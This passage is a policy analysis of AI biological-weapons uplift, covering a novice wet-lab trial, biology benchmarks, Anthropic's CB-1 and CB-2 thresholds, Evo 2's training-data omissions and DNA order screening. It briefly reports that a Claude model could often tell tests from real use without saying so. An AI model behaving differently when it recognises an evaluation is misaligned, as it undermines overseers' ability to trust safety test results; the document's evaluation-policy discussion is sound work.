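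Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring very small volumes of liquid (micropipetting), keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the "core" tasks, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself, and the tasks used unrelated materials so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous.

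The team registered its main measure in advance, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each one came from. After the study ended, but before anyone had seen the results by group, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because it had been able to supply only small amounts of one material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

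### What happened

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did, compared with five in the Internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time, so the trial showed no sign of an effect on this measure.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
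| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The last column divides the AI group's success rate by the Internet group's, and the interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval includes 1, the ratio that would mean AI had no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit, and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the Internet group. This is some evidence that AI helped, but the comparison leaves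 out the people who gave up, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. That is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because someone who gets far in a task also counts as a success at every earlier step. The team also chose the combined analysis after the trial was over. The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave beginners a little help and probably didn't multiply their chances several times over.

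### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the Internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine participants completed them, so one or two lucky participants could change the result.

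If AI had doubled beginners' chances of success, Hong and colleagues would probably still have reported no significant difference. By their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In the Internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded. Given that result, 10 successes among the 77 people in the AI group would have been double the rate, at 13%, but the difference would not have been statistically significant. Nor would 12 successes have been enough (P = 0.064, where the limit is 0.05). The AI group needed 13 successes, about 2.6 times the Internet group's rate, for a significant result on the team's chosen test.

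The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance limit in a one-sided test, and 1.282 corresponds to 90% power. With rates of 6.6% and 13.2%, n is about 350, so a trial that could reliably detect a doubling would need some 700 people. The actual trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped to run it. At the same cost per person, 700 people would cost nearly $9 million, though some of the costs are fixed.

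Detecting a large effect takes far fewer participants. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. About 180 participants would be enough to detect that with 90% power, so a trial not much bigger than this one could detect a big jump in uplift.

Estimates of how much such a jump would add to the actual danger rest on judgement. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% once the forecasters had seen the trial's result. The median was 0.7% if a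 repeat of the trial were to find success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A legislator could use estimates like these to decide what size of effect should trigger a duty, but they are opinions about a very rare event, and the forecasters had just been wrong about the trial. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the virologists' median was 40%.

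### Cheaper tests

Most tests of models' biology skills are done on paper or on a screen. The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which ask how to fix practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

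A written test is useful to a regulator because every model gets the same questions and testers can rerun it as often as they like. METR estimates that the virology test cost about $0.4 million to create. But experts write the questions in technical language and pick out the relevant details, so the score shows how well a model answers when the person asking is competent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a newer model's results, describes the test as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

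Written tests have also lost much of their value as a warning. When models scored below experts, a developer could cite the score as a reason not to worry. Models now exceed experts on many biology tests, and many of the tests are close to saturated, according to the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert score on its question-based tests. A trigger set at expert level would therefore catch the leading models but could no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

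In computer-based uplift studies, researchers give beginners biology problems, let some of them use AI, and compare the answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 with AI. The exception was a set of longer written virology tasks, where beginners scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it.

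A study like this shows whether beginners can get useful answers out of a model, which a written test of the model alone cannot. It needs no laboratory, so researchers can recruit more people and run it faster. But every task ends with an answer on a screen, so the study doesn't show whether participants could have acted on it.

Expert red-teaming can come closer to the feared scenario. For example, teams of testers draft a plan with a model's help, and specialists judge whether it would work. Because nobody carries out the plan, the testers can ask about a real weapon instead of a harmless substitute, but nobody can check whether the specialists are right. The result also depends on how skilled the testers are at getting answers out of the model, and two specialists may disagree about the same plan.

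Red-teaming can be as laborious as laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a pre-release frontier model with ordinary internet access, using teams of non-experts. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams across four weapons domains and three experimental groups.

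### Why high scores and failure at the bench can both be true

In the same year that o3 outperformed nearly all the virologists on a written test, students with access to o3 did no better in the trial than students with a search engine. Low expert scores partly explain this apparent contradiction. Experts got only 21.1% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so a model can beat them comfortably and still get most of the questions wrong. In the computer-based study, too, beginners with AI were wrong more than four times out of five.

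Beginners are more likely than experts to believe a model's wrong answer and lose a week, rather than notice the error and ask again. Hong and colleagues think that beginners also don't know which follow-up questions to ask or which details to include. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a struggling cell culture could give a model a lot of useful information. But people who used the models more or uploaded more pictures did not succeed more often at cell culture, so heavier use alone would not have solved the problem.

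Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because laboratory hand movements are easier to copy than to learn from a description. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the Internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Many commentators took the result as proof that a lack of this hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, held the beginners back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, complicates that explanation. It examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right way to join them.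 This step is purely computational, so a model should be good at it.

According to the original data, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the correct materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Some of the failures that looked like poor hands-on skill came from wrong advice, which the models had often given. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

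This matters for predicting how much newer models will help beginners, because developers can fix bad advice by improving the model, but beginners gain manual skill only through practice. If all 60 people who asked for any materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more able. Even so, it suggests that better advice alone might have doubled the group's success rate on this task.

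### Newer models, trained users and longer projects

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models by early December. The indirect evidence is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts, and that the 2025 models coped much less well with badly written questions. They think a new trial could find greater uplift.

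The forecasters expected much less. After seeing the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. But Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expect.

Tests closer to daily laboratory work still show weaknesses in the newest models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment, then checked each agent's choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on the scientists' decisions. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. A beginner,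 unlike a trained biologist, usually couldn't supply such a hint. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, each run once. OpenAI released a larger set of 100 routine tasks in November. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives as a reason that real laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, a point that also applies to older tests.

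A biology graduate with bad intentions may be a more realistic threat than a complete beginner, and the trial provides almost no evidence about such people. Prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with cell culture, but nearly everyone in the trial was close to the bottom of the experience scale. Trained users could gain more than beginners, because they can spot wrong answers, or less, because they already know much of what the model can provide. METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol for judging novel work. Outside such trials, professional scientists use AI a great deal but seem to get less help from it in the laboratory than at the desk, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research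 but not lab experiments*.

The trial was also short and artificial compared with a real project. Someone with a year could make more attempts, and the AI group's lead in the intermediate steps might then result in finished work. Participants were not allowed to study outside the sessions, which a real attacker could do. On the other hand, they had a free, fully stocked laboratory, and the team had simplified some tasks and separated them from one another. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and make all the stages work together. METR says nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the help AI gives in the real world.

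### Could a trial fit into a 30-day review?

The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 is too short for a trial like this one. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture after about 31 days, and half of the Internet group after about 45 days. A 30-day trial of the same design would end before half of either group had completed a single core task.

The preparation takes far longer. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR sees the shortage of people who can run such a trial as a bigger obstacle than the money, and expects later trials to be quicker now that one team has learned how. Still, the trial cost about $12,400 per participant, compared with $168 for a typical run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range. Testers can also reuse a cyber range for the next model, but a trial needs new recruits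 each time, because someone who has learned to culture cells is no longer a beginner. METR points out that adding another model is easy once a team has recruited its participants, but dividing the same number of people among more models gives each comparison even less statistical power than the original.

METR instead proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside the quick tests that developers run on every model. Each trial would show whether the quick tests still give a reasonable idea of what people can do in a laboratory. If a trial turned out badly, the developer would need to be able to tighten the model's safeguards months after release, so the proposal would work for closed models but not open-weight ones.

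Several useful tests fit into 30 days. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week, although its results were less conclusive on tasks in which the model acts as an agent than on written questions. Government testers could also give a new model the questions that novices asked in the 2025 trial, and check whether its answers would have led the novices to the right materials. The questions would be in real beginners' wording, and for a task like choosing the DNA pieces, the testers could mark the answers against a known solution. They still wouldn't learn how well a beginner could carry out the advice.

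If the law required safeguards only after a trial found a large effect, they could arrive very late. METR notes that the filters developers now use against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. It advises companies to have such filters working before any trial shows they are needed.

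## How Anthropic judges whether a model has reached a weapons threshold

Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against weapons-related requests. Nobody had shown that the model could help a beginner make a weapon, but Anthropic added the safeguards because its tests had not ruled this out.

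### The two thresholds

The policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with the model on 1 September, defines both. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background.

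The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team using such a model could design an agent, check that it works, formulate it and spread it without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

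A model can therefore greatly help a state weapons programme and still fall short of CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but placed it below CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Two weeks before releasing the model, the company had revised the CB-2 threshold in the fourth version of its policy since February. Anthropic (2026) explained that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern", and it published a marked-up copy showing the changes.

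For CB-1 models, Anthropic screens conversations in real time with classifiers and controls who can get an exemption. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, stands ready to respond quickly to new ones, and protects the model's weights from theft. It believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

Since Mythos 5, Anthropic has also restricted some of its models on dual-use biology, research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also involve toxins, as when studies of the toxic parts of snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. The restrictions proved too broad. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according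 to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

These extra restrictions don't follow from the thresholds. In July Anthropic classed Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, the same as Mythos 5, yet gave it only the protections of the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 had the same classification in September but got the wider restrictions. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers make many of their decisions about models that fall between the two thresholds, and proposes warning levels for that range, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks.

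### Why a failed test is more informative than a passed one

Any safe test is easier than making a weapon, so a test can rule the danger out but cannot confirm it. A model that cannot answer practical questions about virology will almost certainly be unable to guide a beginner through growing a virus, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to.

A hypothetical example shows how failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the test 99% of the time while harmless ones pass 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.4%. If it passes, the chance rises to 38%. If models then improve in general and harmless ones pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the chance from 20% to only 21%, which makes the test nearly useless as a warning.

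A failed test is also informative only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic therefore ran many of its weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards removed, and even that version occasionally refused. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that this was not distorting the results much, but added "Yet", suggesting that it could do so later.

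In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. The company could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model had crossed a threshold and stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), were in place. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the tests for Opus 4, a small uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

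Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the level of help that called for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model under them. The test groups were so small that they could reveal only large differences. Because Anthropic had to show that the model was safe, this weak evidence favoured caution. Under a rule that required proof of danger, it would have led to no safeguards.

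That approach works as long as some models fail. Once every new model passes, the developer has to either assume the danger is real, as Anthropic now does for CB-1, or rely on its own judgement, as it now does for CB-2. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the rewritten policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

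### Claude Opus 5.5 and the lower threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The argument is mainly a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Both decisions therefore depend heavily on the scores for Mythos 5.1.

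| Test | Point of comparison | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 is notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts averaged 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades order screening | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens is a "low concern" | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
| Biology experts' rating of uplift, from 0 to 4 | 4 means a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

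The model passed the virology tests, though only narrowly on one of the tasks. It failed the DNA test by a wide margin, but Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that high-scoring designs would work in a living cell. Anthropic thought the results as a whole supported the view that the model "may cross" CB-1.

Anthropic expresses this view with varying confidence within the same document. The summary states that the company judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. A later passage says it is hard to know with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and describes the classification as conservative. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models is a reason for that doubt, because beginners with AI did no better on the main measure than those without it. The difference hardly matters under a voluntary policy, since the safeguards are the same either way. If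 the classification carried a legal duty, the company would have to choose one position.

### What kept Opus 5.5 below the higher threshold

Anthropic relied mostly on people to judge whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-2 threshold. Specialists in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, the score for a model that adds nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. No expert gave it a 4. Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a new or enhanced agent, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

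Another exercise tested defensive planning. The company Frontier Design Group, which also tested Opus 5.5 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), paired five biologists with experts in using AI. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model.

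This result comes close to the wording of CB-2, since people without the rare expertise nearly matched those who had it. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily one of the world's leading experts. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model missed.

Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. It gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and it dismissed real obstacles until users challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught its errors, while others carried them forward. This is good evidence that the model can't lead a team of beginners. It is weaker evidence about CB-2, because a well-resourced team would probably have competent scientists who could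 catch some of the mistakes.

Anthropic also ran two automated tests for CB-2 with the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model designs RNA sequences and Anthropic compares its work with that of 57 people who apply machine learning to biology. In the other, the model predicts how altered shells of a virus called AAV will behave. Both tests cover a small part of the path to a weapon. The RNA test is the newest of the automated CB-2 tests and first appeared in May, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

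### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from its system card. Participants again had 16 hours, this time to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

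No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated one, so expertise still seemed to help. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

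The estimated time saved had nearly doubled in seven weeks, but the flaws in judgement remained, and Anthropic based its decision on the flaws. This makes sense for a threshold that covers the whole path to a weapon, since a single weak step can stop a project. But all these figures are graders' or participants' estimates, and the company has not said how it would weigh one against another.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but not with how Anthropic reaches such verdicts. He thinks its threshold decisions come down to "vibes", and he wants to know what higher score would have triggered CB-2. He also expects that someone will eventually work out how to overcome the ways these models fail, causing a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Something similar happened in Booz Allen's hacking tests, where cheap additional software let weaker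 models catch up with the best.

Anthropic appears to act without waiting for a CB-2 verdict. The public version of the model, Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards, so a late verdict would not leave it unprotected. Mythos 5.2 has weaker protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to it. Those organisations would be the first to get a model with a sudden jump in ability.

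Monitoring is another partial answer. It doesn't depend on a test's predictions, but it can detect misuse only once it has begun. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

### How other developers draw the line

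OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies with different wording. The table gives OpenAI's thresholds from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Either company may have changed its wording since.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons |
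| OpenAI | High: meaningful help with known threats for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a known or new one without people |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore classify the same model differently. A model that can run laboratory robots through every step of making a known pathogen would be Critical, OpenAI's highest level, because no human takes part, but it would be CB-1 under Anthropic's wording because the weapon is not new. A model that helps a leading virologist invent an agent the virologist could not have designed alone could also be Critical for OpenAI. It doesn't clearly meet Anthropic's CB-2, because the model has assisted the scarce expert without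 replacing one.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. A model might help beginners far more than the tools of 2021 did, but no more than a free open-weight model does today. OpenAI could class it as High, even though it would provide no uplift over what people can already use.

### What a regulator could adopt

The rule-out approach to CB-1 would be fairly easy to write into law. A regulator could set cutoff scores for several inexpensive tests in advance and require safeguards for any model that reaches them, unless the developer can show by other means that the model is safe. The developer couldn't avoid this requirement by arguing that a high score doesn't prove danger, because the rule wouldn't require proof of danger. Smaller models that score below the cutoffs would be exempt. Most leading models would probably reach the cutoffs, so in practice their developers would have a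 standing duty to have biological safeguards. Anthropic has met a voluntary version of this duty since May 2025. The large cut in blocks in August suggests that the main burden falls on ordinary biologists, so the law would also need exemptions for them.

A regulator could also adopt the team exercises. Sixteen hours of work, plus grading, would fit within the 30-day window of Executive Order 14409. The government could choose the participants and graders itself, perhaps from the weapons laboratories, and keep the scenario secret until the exercise begins.

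The CB-2 decision is much harder to copy. Anthropic wrote and revised the threshold, ran most of the tests, weighed the results and then sold the model. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, has been able to request an external review of the company's periodic risk reports and approve the reviewers. But a reviewer can only check whether Anthropic's judgement was reasonable, because there is no stated score to check it against.

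Laws that only require developers to publish their safety frameworks do not solve this problem. A regulator would have to specify in advance which result determines whether a model has reached the threshold, and that choice could change the conclusion. If the criterion were whether graders can tell specialists' plans from those of generalists using the model, Mythos 5.1 would arguably have reached the threshold in September. If it were a feasibility score above 3 out of 10, Mythos 5.2 would still have been below it in November.

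## Specialised biology models and the screening of DNA orders

Anthropic wrote its weapons thresholds for models that people talk to, but biologists also use AI models that cannot hold a conversation. A biological design model learns from genetic or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. During training, it predicts the next letter in a sequence and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. Each letter stands for one of the four bases of DNA or one of the twenty amino acids in proteins. Some models work on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins instead. With enough training, a sequence model can estimate whether a mutation will damage a gene, or write a new sequence that has a fair chance of working in a cell.

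A model like this can't help a beginner work out why a cell culture keeps dying. It outputs more sequence, and judging whether the sequence is any good takes training. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised in January, several experts said that chatbots bring biological knowledge to a wider range of people, while others worried more that design tools may let sophisticated actors do more than they can now. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate danger, and AI-assisted design of pathogens the one with the worst long-term consequences. The distinction between chatbots and design tools is becoming less clear, though, because an AI agent can run a design tool for its user.

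### Evo 2 and the viruses its makers left out

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released a design model called Evo 2 in February 2025 with partners including Nvidia and Stanford University. The larger version has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other living things. The institute published the weights, the code and the training data, and its licence lets anyone use and modify the model, even commercially.

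It deliberately left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans, other animals and plants. As intended, Evo 2 performed poorly on these viruses in the institute's own tests.

The first Evo model, from 2024, had the same gap in its training data. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* uses it as an example of a safeguard that fails after release, because users can add the harmful viral data back through further training. This training takes skill, so the omission still protects against casual misuse. But the skilled people a design model could help most could also undo the safeguard.

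### Would the usual triggers catch it?

Executive Order 14409 would not cover Evo 2, because the model has no hacking ability. A revenue threshold, such as the $500 million a year in California's SB 53, would probably not cover its developer, a nonprofit institute that gives the model away.

Checking the computing-power triggers takes a short calculation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each letter of training data:

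6 × (40 × 10⁹ parameters) × (9.3 × 10¹² letters) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The same sum for the first Evo model, with 7 billion parameters and about 300 billion letters, gives roughly 10²².

| Model or legal threshold | Training operations |
|---|---|
| First Evo model (2024) | about 10²² |
| Executive Order 14110, biology models (revoked) | 10²³ |
| Evo 2 (2025) | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| European Union, presumption of "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
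| Executive Order 14110, all models (revoked), and SB 53 | 10²⁶ |

Training Evo 2 used about a forty-fifth of the computing power that would bring it under SB 53. A similar model would also fall below that threshold, whatever its developer's revenue. Only the Biden order's special threshold for biology models would have covered Evo 2, and President Trump revoked that order a month before the model came out. The first Evo model was below even the biology threshold.

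A legislator could bring back a low computing threshold for biology models, but computing power measures only the amount of training, regardless of the data used. A model trained only on plant genomes could exceed a threshold of 10²³ operations and be of no use to anyone planning an attack, while a smaller model trained on dangerous viruses could stay below it.

### Rules aimed at data and tools

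Training data may be a better target for controls. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's abilities, including those that worry biosecurity experts, are closely tied to the type of data it learns from. The omission from Evo 2's training data relied on this link. If the most sensitive data were also harder to obtain, users would find it harder to add back what a developer had left out.

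*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), which the Belfer Center published on 18 August, makes a similar proposal. It recommends a federal office to oversee biological data, with access to high-risk data sets tightened according to their sensitivity. AI developers would also have to be more open about the biological data they train on. The proposal would cover small nonprofits as easily as large companies. It would do little about viral genomes that researchers have already published, so it would mainly help with data that laboratories have yet to produce.

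For AI tools, the report recommends federal rules for advanced models and autonomous laboratories that exceed set thresholds of computing power and biological capability, "independently or when combined". Covering combinations matters because an agent and the design tool it operates might each fall below the thresholds alone. Developers would have to test for biological risk before release, monitor misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body such as CAISI would set the standards. Companies that arrange independent audits and thorough red-teaming could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits.

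If the rules covered only models that crossed both the computing and capability thresholds, a computing threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt Evo 2 no matter what it could design. The capability threshold would also be hard to test. The natural test of a design tool is to build what it designs and see whether it works, which nobody should do with a dangerous virus. Testers can use harmless stand-ins, such as the AAV shells in Anthropic's tests, but they must then argue about how far the results apply to dangerous viruses.

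### How DNA screening works

Evo 2 produces designs as text, which somebody then has to turn into DNA. In 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and they had to make the DNA to find out which designs worked. Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies, which gives the supplier a chance to stop a dangerous order, whichever model helped to design it.

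Suppliers screen an order by comparing it with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and by checking who the customer is and whether the purchase makes sense. Both checks are necessary because a match alone says little about whether an order is legitimate. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order part of a virus, but someone with no connection to any laboratory probably doesn't.

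Some laboratories now own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site. When they use one, there is no outside order to screen, so controls have to be built into the machine or applied by the company that sells it.

Screening was voluntary for most of its history in the United States. The government first issued guidance in 2010, and the industry turned it into standards that it updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Many large suppliers follow a shared protocol. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for instance, says in *Sequence Screening* that it belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose guidelines cover both the sequence and the customer. But careful screening requires companies to pay for software and staff, so competitors that don't screen carefully can charge less.

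### United States policy since May 2025

In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that made federal life sciences funding conditional on scientists buying synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that screened orders. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, sets out this requirement in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave the White House science office (OSTP) 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

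The office took 18 months to replace the DNA framework. In a letter of 24 June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that after more than 400 days, nobody outside could tell whether a new framework existed. A separate White House policy of 20 July covered high-risk research itself and called for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The replacement framework appeared on 5 November as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6.

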